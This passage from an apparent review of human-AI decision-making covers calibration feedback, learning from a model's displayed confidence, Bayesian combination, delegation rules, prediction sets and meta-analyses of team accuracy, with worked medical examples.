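The trainees had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group. Untrained people said they were certain on 22% of the questions and were right on 85% of those. Trainees claimed certainty less than half as often and were right in 96% of those cases. The researchers evidently tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident.

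The last row of the table compares the easier half of the questions with the harder half. If people get 10 percentage points more of the easy questions right, their confidence on those questions should also be 10 points higher. The trainees did no better on this than people without training. They had learned to be less sure in general, but not to tell hard questions from easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore wonder whether the trainees were lucky that the test was about as hard as their training questions. With much harder questions, they might have been overconfident again.

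Summary feedback has also helped with forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and those who received summaries of their calibration became better calibrated. Stone and Opel likewise found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

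The effect extends beyond laboratory volunteers. Dutch weather forecasters in the Zierikzee experiment also received calibration feedback, and *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared their first year of forecasts with their second. Later researchers count this as a success for calibration feedback. By the second year, though, the forecasters also had more experience of stating probabilities, and comparing the two years can't by itself separate the effect of feedback from that of experience.

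### Practicing with an overcautious model

Collecting hundreds of judgments with known outcomes from every trainee is expensive. A model's probabilities cost almost nothing once the model exists, so the experiment with blood cells in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether novices could learn from those instead. The 300 participants, recruited online, first looked at 40 labeled examples of cancerous and healthy cells. Then they went through three phases:

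1. They judged the probability that each of 100 cells was cancerous and saw the correct answer after each judgment.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw the model's output after each judgment instead of the correct answer.
3. They judged 180 cells with no feedback and no model. The better their Brier score, the higher their chance of a $4 bonus.

Participants knew that half the cells were cancerous and that the model was right about 94% of the time. The model had been trained on pooled human probabilities, so its confidence was lower than its accuracy justified. One group of 100 people saw these original probabilities. A second group saw recalibrated ones, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third saw only "cancerous" or "healthy". For each cell, all three displays gave the same classification, so the groups differed only in the confidence information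 they saw.

| Model output shown | Calibration error, phase 1 | Calibration error, phase 3 | Correct classifications, phase 1 | Gain by phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | little changed | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Yes or no | 0.067 | little changed | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated, and its difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant. All the groups got slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them.

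Half the cells were cancerous, so the base-rate uncertainty in the Brier score is 0.25. In phase 1, the group that later saw the original probabilities had a resolution of 0.058, so its score was roughly $0.063 - 0.058 + 0.25 = 0.255$, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. By phase 3, its resolution was about 0.068 and its score about 0.223. Better calibration accounts for around two thirds of that improvement. The rest came from better discrimination, but the group's gain there was not clearly larger than that of the other groups.

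The researchers also fitted an LLO map to the participants' answers. In phase 1 the slope $\alpha$ was below 0.3 in every group, which means the answers were far too extreme. The slope then rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in the group with the original probabilities. Judging by the slope alone, a stated 95% corresponded to about a 70% chance of cancer before the change and about 83% after it. The slope hardly changed in the other two groups.

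People could have become less extreme by moving all their answers toward 50%, or by learning which cells are hard and lowering their confidence for those. To tell which had happened, the researchers recalibrated everyone's answers from before and after the practice. If people had moved every answer toward 50% by the same rule, recalibration would reverse the move and the two sets would look alike. If they had learned which cells are hard, the later set should still be more spread out, because they could now separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The later answers were only very slightly more spread out, and no more so for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen yes or no. This comparison was not preregistered, and the researchers judged it from graphs without a statistical test, but it agrees with the results on discrimination. The participants seem to have picked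 up a general level of confidence from the model, much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did from their summaries.

That would explain why the better-calibrated display didn't help. The novices were right about 70% of the time but answered as if they were nearly certain. A model that is right 94% of the time and displays matching confidence gives them no example of lower confidence to follow. The overcautious model happened to display confidence closer to what the novices' own accuracy justified.

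The best number to display for making a decision may therefore be the wrong one to learn from. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence led people to better decisions while they could see the advice, but here muted confidence led to better judgments after the advice was gone. The researchers suggest keeping the calibrated probability available and accurately described, and openly labeling any version softened for teaching. They also suggest adapting the softened version to each learner, which would require first measuring the learner's accuracy.

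### Would it work for experts?

The researchers say it is not yet known whether the result holds for trained experts. If learners mainly pick up a level of confidence, the effect should depend on how accurate and how confident the expert already is. A pathologist who classified cells as well as the model and adopted the overcautious display's level of confidence would have the same calibration error as that display, around 0.036. The recalibrated display, which did not help the novices, would be better for her, giving an error of about 0.005.

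Softening, which moves probabilities toward 50% from both sides, would not correct the reluctance to say yes that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found in experts. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the novices took their final test in the same session, which typically lasted less than an hour.

When an expert works with a model every day, her confidence may shift toward the model's even if nobody intends it to. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with a model, then 40 alone again. In the middle round, the model was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence also averaged 80%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

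During the middle round, people's average confidence moved closer to the model's, and it remained closer than at the start after the model was removed. Their accuracy did not change. It made no clear difference whether the model advised them, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched. About three quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving toward the model made their calibration worse. Calibration improved for a small minority who were overconfident and more confident than the model.

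At the start, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later rounds, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. So people's confidence no longer indicated who was better at the task, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to decide whose judgment to follow.

Half the participants saw the correct answer after each prediction, and this feedback reduced their drift toward the model's confidence. By the last round, their confidence was not clearly closer to the model's than at the start. No group did all three rounds without a model, so some of the drift may have come from people growing surer as the task became familiar. Familiarity can't explain all of it, because some participants who had been surer than the model became less sure. The blood-cell experiment, in which groups saw the same classifications with different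 confidence levels, is better evidence that the displayed confidence itself has an effect.

### Does calibration help people use a model?

Good calibration seems to matter more to people who work with a model than to people who work alone. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to state the probability that the person in each photograph of a face was over 21. Everyone judged some photographs unaided, and about two thirds of the participants saw a calibrated model's probability for the others. Unaided, only about 6% of people did better than the model.

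The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and average accuracy. This is a looser standard than requiring confidence to match accuracy at every stated probability, but an alternative measure gave similar results. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

Working with the model raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained another 1.4 points, about 20% of the average gain. Calibration made no detectable difference to accuracy among equally able people who never saw the model. The researchers estimated that someone whose ability was one standard deviation below average, and who knew it, gained nearly 10 points, while someone one standard deviation above average with a poor sense of their own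 ability gained fewer than 3. Overconfident people lost out mainly when the model was right, and underconfident people when it was wrong.

Better calibration might also narrow the differences in accuracy between people. Without the model, a person at the 75th percentile was 5.8 points more accurate than one at the 25th. With the model, the gap was 3.9 points, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would shrink to 2.3 if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They did not train anyone, so their estimate assumes that people who have learned good calibration would use a model as well as people who already had it, and the two groups could easily differ.

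*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) first compared three ways of training people's confidence, using 241 participants who predicted incomes without a model. One group explained why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. A second group bet on their answers. A third group practiced on 20 cases, learned after each one whether their answer was right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a summary of their calibration. Explaining and feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. Participants found explaining tiring. The untrained participants were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs.

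The researchers then used the feedback method on about half of 117 people who worked with a model that was right 75% of the time. The trained participants ended up more accurate than both the untrained ones and the model. However, their first answers, given before they saw the model's, were already right 78% of the time, and seeing the model's answers did not raise that figure significantly. When a participant and the model disagreed at first, the trained participants were no more likely than the untrained ones to settle on the right answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better initial judgments rather than from complementarity with the model, and the extra practice with correct answers may account for much of it.

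When they disagreed with the model, trained participants were more likely than untrained ones to go with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the model's. This is sensible when both the person and the model are calibrated, but even a calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, or unsure and right. In those cases, trained participants made more mistakes than untrained ones. Training reduced errors only when the model was confident and right, or unsure and wrong.

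### Knowing when the model is reliable

A person who knows her own accuracy still needs to know how much to trust the model on each case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people this. Its 272 participants predicted whether somebody earned more than $80,000. The model was right in 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

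| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Model's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and the model's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the model would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the model had been right for a group. The tree was a rough guide, correctly classifying only 66% of cases in a balanced set of the model's right and wrong answers.

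Telling people that the model was right 80% of the time did not significantly improve their results over working alone. The number was the same for every case, so it couldn't help them decide when to disagree. Showing them the model's accuracy on similar cases did help, but only slightly more or less than showing its ordinary confidence score. A hospital whose model already reports a reasonably calibrated probability may therefore gain little by also showing its accuracy on similar cases.

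Both numbers also did harm in some cases. The researchers had chosen the model's eight wrong answers so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were both low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, those who saw either number were less likely to follow the wrong answers when the numbers were low and more likely to follow them when the numbers were high. In the misleading cases, the odds of following the model were about 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy on similar cases, as with the answer alone.

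*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which some of the same researchers apply these results to physicians, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures don't support this. At most, seeing that accuracy misled people somewhat less than seeing the confidence score did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes from a short table of facts, so they had little chance of knowing anything about a case that the model did not. A doctor would need such knowledge to doubt a confident but wrong answer.

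## Combining judgments and delegating cases

A doctor who sees a model's probability has to decide how much weight to give it. Combination replaces that decision with a rule that merges the two judgments, and delegation replaces it with a rule that assigns the case to either the doctor or the model. Both methods need more than a calibrated doctor and a calibrated model.

### Combining by Bayes' rule

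Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a patient has disease A, and the doctor says that it is A. In the past, she has said A for 80% of the patients who had it and for 30% of those who didn't. Of 100 patients to whom the model gives a 60% chance, 60 have the disease, and she says A for 48 of them. She also says A for 12 of the 40 who don't have it. So 48 of the 60 patients for whom she says A have the disease, and the combined probability is 80%. If she had said that it was not A, the combined probability would be 30%, because 12 of the 40 patients for whom she says this have the disease.

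Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, extend this calculation to any number of diagnoses. Write $y$ for the true diagnosis, $h$ for the expert's and $m$ for the model's output. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(y=j \mid h=i,\, m) \;\propto\; P(h=i \mid y=j,\, m)\; P(y=j \mid m)$$

The last factor is the model's calibrated probability for diagnosis $j$, or $m_j$. The factor before it is harder to estimate, because it requires the expert's error rates separately for every possible output of the model. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore assume that once the true diagnosis is fixed, the expert's answer does not depend on the model's output. The factor then reduces to $\phi_{ij}$, the share of patients with diagnosis $j$ for whom the expert says $i$, and the rule becomes

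$$P(y=j \mid h=i,\, m) = \frac{\phi_{ij}\, m_j}{\sum_k \phi_{ik}\, m_k}$$

The table of $\phi_{ij}$ values is the expert's confusion matrix. With ten diagnoses it has 100 entries, which would normally take a lot of data to estimate. Kerrigan and colleagues start from the guess that the expert is about as accurate as the model and equally good at every diagnosis, then adjust it to the data. On their image tasks, ten cases with known answers were enough to produce a useful rule.

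The expert only has to name a diagnosis, so only the model's confidence needs to be calibrated. In the example, the doctor's "not A" multiplies the odds of A by 0.2/0.7, which is enough to overturn the model only if its probability is below 78%. Suppose the model says 90% when the correct figure is 70%. Her "not A" should bring the probability down to 40%, but the formula gives 72%, so the combination keeps A when it should have rejected it. Kerrigan and colleagues tested the effect of miscalibration by exaggerating a network's confidence without changing its answers, and the combination's error rate approached the network's own. When they reduced the confidence instead, the error rate approached the human's.

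### Counting the same evidence twice

The independence assumption fails when the expert and the model look at the same evidence. Suppose the 60% is the best possible estimate from a scan, and the doctor has seen nothing but that scan. Her answer adds no information, so the probability should stay at 60% whatever she says. The formula still moves it to 80% or 30%, because it counts the scan once through the model and again through her answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the formula makes this error whenever the model makes the best use of the shared input and the expert's answers are at all informative.

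One way around the problem is to fit a second model to past cases, with the expert's answer and the first model's output as inputs. If her answers add nothing, the second model can learn to give them no weight. This approach needs more data, though. Kerrigan and colleagues tried a version of it and found slightly lower error rates in some cases, but only with many more labeled examples.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the effect of shared evidence using noisy photographs in 16 categories, which 145 people had labeled. They adjusted an image classifier's confidence in steps and combined each version with a human label by Bayes' rule. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. Kerrigan and colleagues had found on the same photographs that a calibrated classifier combined better than one that was far too confident or far too cautious. Both findings can hold if rough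 calibration helps but the best setting is slightly away from the best-calibrated one, perhaps because some underconfidence offsets the double counting of shared evidence.

A second test used photographs of skin lesions, with small models playing the doctors so that the researchers could control what each one saw. One doctor saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The other three saw the image, and one of them also saw those facts. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination by every measure with the doctor that didn't see the image, but it never gave the best-calibrated combination with the other three. With a doctor that duplicated the classifier, accuracy was highest when the classifier was worst calibrated. When the researchers corrupted the doctors' answers with random errors or a bias toward one diagnosis, the pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons.

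This suggests that a hospital planning to combine judgments by Bayes' rule might do better to ask the doctor about the patient's history and examination, and leave the image to the model. But the doctors were simulated, and a real doctor may notice things in the image that the model misses.

### What happens to each party's calibration

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined probability preserves the model's calibration when the independence assumption holds. For example, 80% of the patients with a combined probability of 80% have the disease, and this is still true if we count only the patients to whom the model had given 60%.

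The combined probability generally does not preserve the expert's calibration. Suppose the model gives each of 700 patients a 60% chance of having disease A. After talking to them, the doctor privately gives 400 a 90% chance and 300 a 20% chance, and both figures are correct. Nalisnick and colleagues treat an expert's diagnosis as a random draw from her own probabilities, so she says A for 360 of the 400 and 60 of the 300. This produces the same error rates as in the first example, and the formula assigns 80% to all 420 patients. Yet 360 of them have a 90% chance of the disease and 60 have a 20% chance, a difference the doctor knew but could not convey in one-word diagnoses.

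A doctor who always named the likelier diagnosis would avoid this loss, since she would say A for the 400 and not for the 300. But she would still give the same answer at 55% as at 95%. Asking for her probability would separate these cases, but it helps only if her probabilities are calibrated. That is a reason to train an expert's confidence even when a formula makes the final decision. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest two alternatives, collecting several independent answers from her or multicalibrating the model to her confidence, as in human-aligned calibration.

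### Asking only when it pays

Combination requires the expert's judgment on every case. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, propose to ask her only when the expected cost of the model's errors exceeds her fee, and then to combine the two answers by Bayes' rule. With $c$ for the model's confidence, the condition is

$$\text{fee} < \text{cost of an error} \times (1 - c)$$

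If an error costs 100 and a consultation 10, the software consults her whenever the model's confidence is below 90%.

This condition treats the doctor's answer as if it removed all risk of error. In the example, she can't overturn a diagnosis of A when confidence in it is above 78%, so between 78% and 90% the hospital would pay for consultations that never change the decision. Below 78%, her answer raises the chance of a correct decision from $c$ to $0.8c + 0.7(1-c)$. At 60%, that is a gain of 16 percentage points, which is worth 16, and her fee is 10. The gain falls to 10 points at 67%, and above that level consulting her costs more than it saves. A sensible rule for consulting her therefore has to account for her accuracy.

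### Learning when to delegate

Delegation makes this comparison directly. The best rule, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive for the case where all errors are equally bad, sends a case with input $x$ to the expert if

$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_j P(y = j \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the model's confidence in its preferred answer, provided the model is calibrated.

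To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag use past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's. They give a neural network one output for each diagnosis and an extra one for "defer", with weights $q$ that add up to 1. On each case, training minimizes

$$-\log q_{\text{correct diagnosis}} \;-\; \mathbb 1[\text{expert was right}]\, \log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Weight on the correct diagnosis always lowers this loss, and weight on "defer" also lowers it if the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the weight on each diagnosis becomes proportional to its probability, and the weight on "defer" to the expert's chance of being right. If two diagnoses have probabilities of 80% and 20% and the expert has a 74% chance of being right, dividing each number by their sum gives weights of 46%, 11% and 43%. The largest weight is on a diagnosis, so the network doesn't defer to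 the expert.

A simpler method is to train the model alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same rule. With a simple model it can fail, because the model doesn't adapt to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a straight line can separate the ill from the healthy only in the smaller one. A line fitted to all the patients classifies neither group well. Joint training fits the line to the smaller group and sends the larger one to the expert, so the team makes few mistakes. But the jointly trained model may do badly if it ever has to handle the expert's cases.

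### Information that a delegation rule lacks

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a delegation rule is optimal only if it estimates the expert's accuracy in groups small enough to separate the cases where she is more accurate from those where the model is. They also recommend giving the rule the model's output, which many implementations leave out.

If the expert's advantage comes from side information, no grouping of the inputs is fine enough to capture it. Suppose a model is correct for 80% of a group of patients with identical inputs, whether or not they have an informative history that only the doctor hears. The 40% of patients with such a history are the ones she judges best. She is correct for 95% of them and 60% of the rest, or 74% overall. A rule that sees only the inputs therefore never defers to her, and the team is correct for 80% of the group. A rule with access to the history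 would send her the 40% and leave the rest to the model, for an accuracy of $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 86\%$.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combination is the more natural choice when the expert knows a lot that the model doesn't. In this example, whether this holds depends on what the expert reports. If she only names a diagnosis, the formula uses her average accuracy of 74% (assuming she is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients), which is too low to overturn a model at 80%. Her answer still improves the probability, which rises to 92% when she agrees and falls to 58% when she disagrees, but the decisions stay the same as the model's. If she also reports whether the patient's history was informative, the formula follows her diagnosis in the cases where it was, and the team reaches 86% accuracy.

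The doctor could also choose the cases herself. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement, in which the human decides whether to hand over a case based on what she can observe. The doctor would keep the patients with an informative history and again reach 86%, but she would have to take every patient's history first.

Greenwood and colleagues show that the best model for such a team can differ greatly from the model that performs best alone. For example, software might set the highest price worth paying for a flight. The traveler knows whether the trip is for business, and the software has data on whether fares are low or high that day. The right limit is $200 for any business trip. For a private trip it is $60 when fares are low and $140 when they are high. All four situations are equally common.

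On her own, the traveler sets the right limits for business trips but sets $100 for every private trip, which is always $40 too high or too low. Software designed to do as well as possible on all trips sets compromise limits of $130 and $170. Its average squared error on private trips is 2,900, compared with her 1,600, so she never uses it. Software designed only for private trips would set $60 and $140. Its average squared error over all trips is twice that of the compromise software, but she would use it only for private trips, and every limit would be right. Finding the best model for a team like this is computationally hard in general. A designer can instead repeatedly retrain the model on the cases people hand over, which often worked well in simulations but did not always find the best design.

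### When the expert changes

A delegation rule also depends on the expert's accuracy staying the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) instead lets that accuracy vary over time. If the doctor's average accuracy in the example rose from 74% to 82%, the rule should start sending her these patients, and if she grew tired or lost practice, it should send her fewer.

It is hard to notice when an expert has improved. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) points out that an expert's errors are generally unavailable for cases nobody asked her about. If a delegation rule never sends a doctor certain patients, it collects no evidence that she has improved on them, so it would have to send her some as a test. This matters for calibration feedback because training that makes the doctor more accurate also makes any older delegation rule out of date. The paper also proposes correcting an expert's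 answer after asking for it, instead of always using it unchanged, which brings delegation closer to combining judgments.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these methods need records of how the expert and the model perform on the same cases, or an assumption that replaces those records. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, calibration can't replace them.

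- The outcome is yes or no, and only the share of correct answers counts.
- Two or more parties state probabilities, and each party is calibrated on its own.
- A fixed rule, with no randomness, turns these probabilities into a yes or no and uses nothing else.

Call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the population of cases. The theorem states that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party states exactly 0% or 100%. (If the favored party states exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.)

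The following 18 patients show how two sensible rules can fail.

| Doctor | Model | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 100% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 33% | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 75% | 6 | 6 |
| 33% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives eight patients a 75% chance of being ill, and six of them are. Each party alone diagnoses 15 of the 18 patients correctly. A rule that follows the more confident party gets only 14 right, as does a rule that averages the two probabilities. Both rules wrongly diagnose illness in the four patients for whom one party's probability is 75% and the other's is 33%.

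The proof covers any rule that doesn't always follow one party. For each party, such a rule must contradict that party at some combination of stated probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a population for each party in which the rule is wrong at that combination, does worse than the party it contradicts, and does no better than the others. Mixing these populations gives one in which the rule does worse than every party.

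The exception for certainty is useful because when a calibrated party assigns 100% probability to an answer, nothing anyone else knows can change it. A rule that follows the doctor except when the model is certain gets 16 of the 18 right. A 95% prediction is not safe to follow in the same way, because the true frequency could be far from 95% among the cases where the other party disagrees.

The theorem rules out any guarantee based on calibration alone for averaging, majority voting or following the more confident party. It does not show that these rules usually fail, and it does not apply to rules fitted to joint records. Someone who had seen enough patients like these 18 would learn that estimates of 75% and 33% together mean the patient is healthy, and would get all 18 right. Peng and colleagues identify independence, which the Bayesian formula assumes, as the other condition that makes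 successful combination possible. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) adds that when the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can construct strategies with guaranteed gains, even without fully knowing how good each source is.

The theorem also depends on the measure of success. Under squared error, the average of two forecasts never does worse than the less accurate one. For the 18 patients, the average has a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.120 for each party alone, although it leads to more wrong diagnoses. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers.

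Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter benchmark, a hypothetical oracle that picks the better of the two answers in each case. No delegation rule can beat it, because delegation also picks one of the two answers. Averaging can beat it when the task is to estimate a quantity. If the true value is 10 and the two estimates are 8 and 13, the average of 10.5 is closer than either. For yes-or-no outcomes, no rule that stays between the two stated probabilities can beat the oracle, because one of those probabilities is always at least as close to the outcome as any value between them. The benchmark is so demanding that missing it is only weak evidence against a team. In the example with the telling history, the team's 86% clearly beats the model's 80% and the doctor's 74%, but the oracle would reach about 95% if the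 model's and doctor's errors were independent.

### Narrowing the options

Prediction sets divide the work on each case. The model narrows the possible answers to a short list, and the expert chooses from it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, build the list with a method that does not need a calibrated model. Suppose somebody takes 99 past cases, looks up the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each, and finds that it was at least 15% in 90 of them. The software then lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. For new patients from the same population, the list will contain the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time. (The guarantee is an average over the possible samples of past cases.)

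A lower cutoff makes the list longer and the choice harder, while a higher one leaves out the correct answer more often. Straitouri and colleagues use the expert's confusion matrix to estimate her chance of being right at each cutoff, then choose the cutoff with the highest estimate. Suppose that among patients with pneumonia, she diagnoses pneumonia in 60%, heart failure in 30% and bronchitis in 10%. If the list leaves out heart failure, they assume that her other answers keep their proportions, so she would be right for 60/70, or 86%. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) relies on a weaker assumption, that removing wrong answers from the list never makes her do worse.

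The expert has to choose from the list even if she thinks the correct answer is missing. If she could choose an unlisted answer, the result would again depend on her knowing when to trust the model. But a doctor can't use side information that points to an unlisted diagnosis. Straitouri and colleagues accept that in extreme circumstances an expert should be able to switch the system off.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly calibrated model does not always produce the best list of options for an expert to choose from. For example, a patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the patient has A, the expert picks among the three at random. When the patient has B or C, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise says A, so she never confuses B with C. With all three diseases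 on the list, she is right 49% of the time, which is the best that any list of the most probable diseases can achieve. If the list contains only B and C, she is right whenever the patient has one of them, which is 60% of the time.

The most accurate list therefore leaves out the most probable disease, and every patient who has it gets a wrong diagnosis. Few hospitals would accept that, so average accuracy is probably the wrong goal here. De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the most accurate list is computationally hard in general. Their faster approximate method uses the expert's confusion matrix and never does worse than the standard lists, by its own estimate of her accuracy.

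In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the human and the AI build the list together. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* describes two requirements for such a list. If the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis, the AI should keep it with high probability. If the correct diagnosis is missing, the AI should add it with high probability. The doctor contributes knowledge before the model removes anything, which addresses the main weakness of a list that the model draws up alone.

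### The arrangements compared

The table compares these arrangements with advice and with calibration feedback in both directions.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the expert | What it assumes | How it fails | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A decision after seeing the model's output | She can tell when to follow the model | She follows wrong advice or overrules good advice | The expert |
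| Combination by Bayes' rule | A diagnosis for every case | A calibrated model, stable error rates, and independent answers once the truth is fixed | It counts shared evidence twice and ignores how sure she is | A formula |
| Delegation by a rule | Decisions on the cases she receives, and a record of past ones | The model's input shows where she is better, and her accuracy is stable | It misses her side information and goes out of date | The expert or the model, as the rule determines |
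| Delegation by the expert | A first look at every case | She knows which kinds of cases the model handles better | She keeps or hands over the wrong cases | The expert or the model, as she chooses |
| Prediction sets | A choice from a short list | New cases resemble past ones, and a shorter list helps her | The correct answer is not on the list | The expert, within the list |
| Feedback from the expert to the model | Labels for a sample of cases | Correct labels and a representative sample | Experts' shared mistakes become the standard, and side information about one patient has almost no effect | Whoever decided before |
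| Feedback from the expert's confidence to the model's | Her confidence before she sees the model's number, then a decision | Enough past outcomes at each level of her confidence | Patients about whom she is equally sure for different reasons get the same correction | The expert |
| Feedback to the expert | Many stated probabilities, and time to practice | Outcomes, or a model whose confidence suits her accuracy | She changes her general level of confidence without learning which cases are hard | The expert |

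## What human-AI teams have gained in tests

In the last section's example, a doctor and a model reached 86% accuracy together because the numbers were invented so that she had something to add and a rule could identify when she did. In tests with real people and models, people have on average done better with a model than without one, but the pair has done worse than the better of the two, person or model, would have done alone.

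### A hundred experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons. The researchers compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

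Results varied a great deal around this average. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better party when people chose among fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better.

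One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns, with the same interface and equally accurate AIs. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and the figures are consistent with this. Someone who followed their own opinion on a random 22% of the hotel reviews, and the AI on the rest, would also have scored 69%. Any such random mixture for the birds would have scored between 73% and 81%, so people must have had some idea of which answers to trust to reach 90%.

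In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis therefore mostly measures the effect of advice and provides little evidence about combination or delegation. Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few data the true figure could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87. Displaying the AI's confidence made no detectable difference, but this result only compares studies that displayed confidence with studies that didn't, without accounting for how well calibrated the confidence was.

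### The effect of feedback

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how far to trust the AI or themselves. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recorded how each study in the same 74 papers was set up. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right.

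Ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the outcomes. Teams in those conditions did slightly better than the better of the human and the AI alone (0.12), while teams without feedback did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak, since the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't.

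The evidence that feedback helps was stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers. Teams given explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone, while teams given both scored 0.30 above. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and seeing outcomes would let them learn how often the AI is right. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited teams better.

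In the three studies that had data on each case, participants learned over time to side with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals to go by, but not otherwise. Learning to follow a better AI brings a team closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it, people also have to learn when not to follow the AI.

### Reviews of medical studies

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, about 86% of which reported positive results. But "positive" usually meant better than clinicians without AI, and it could refer to speed or to how willingly clinicians accepted the system. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show complementarity.

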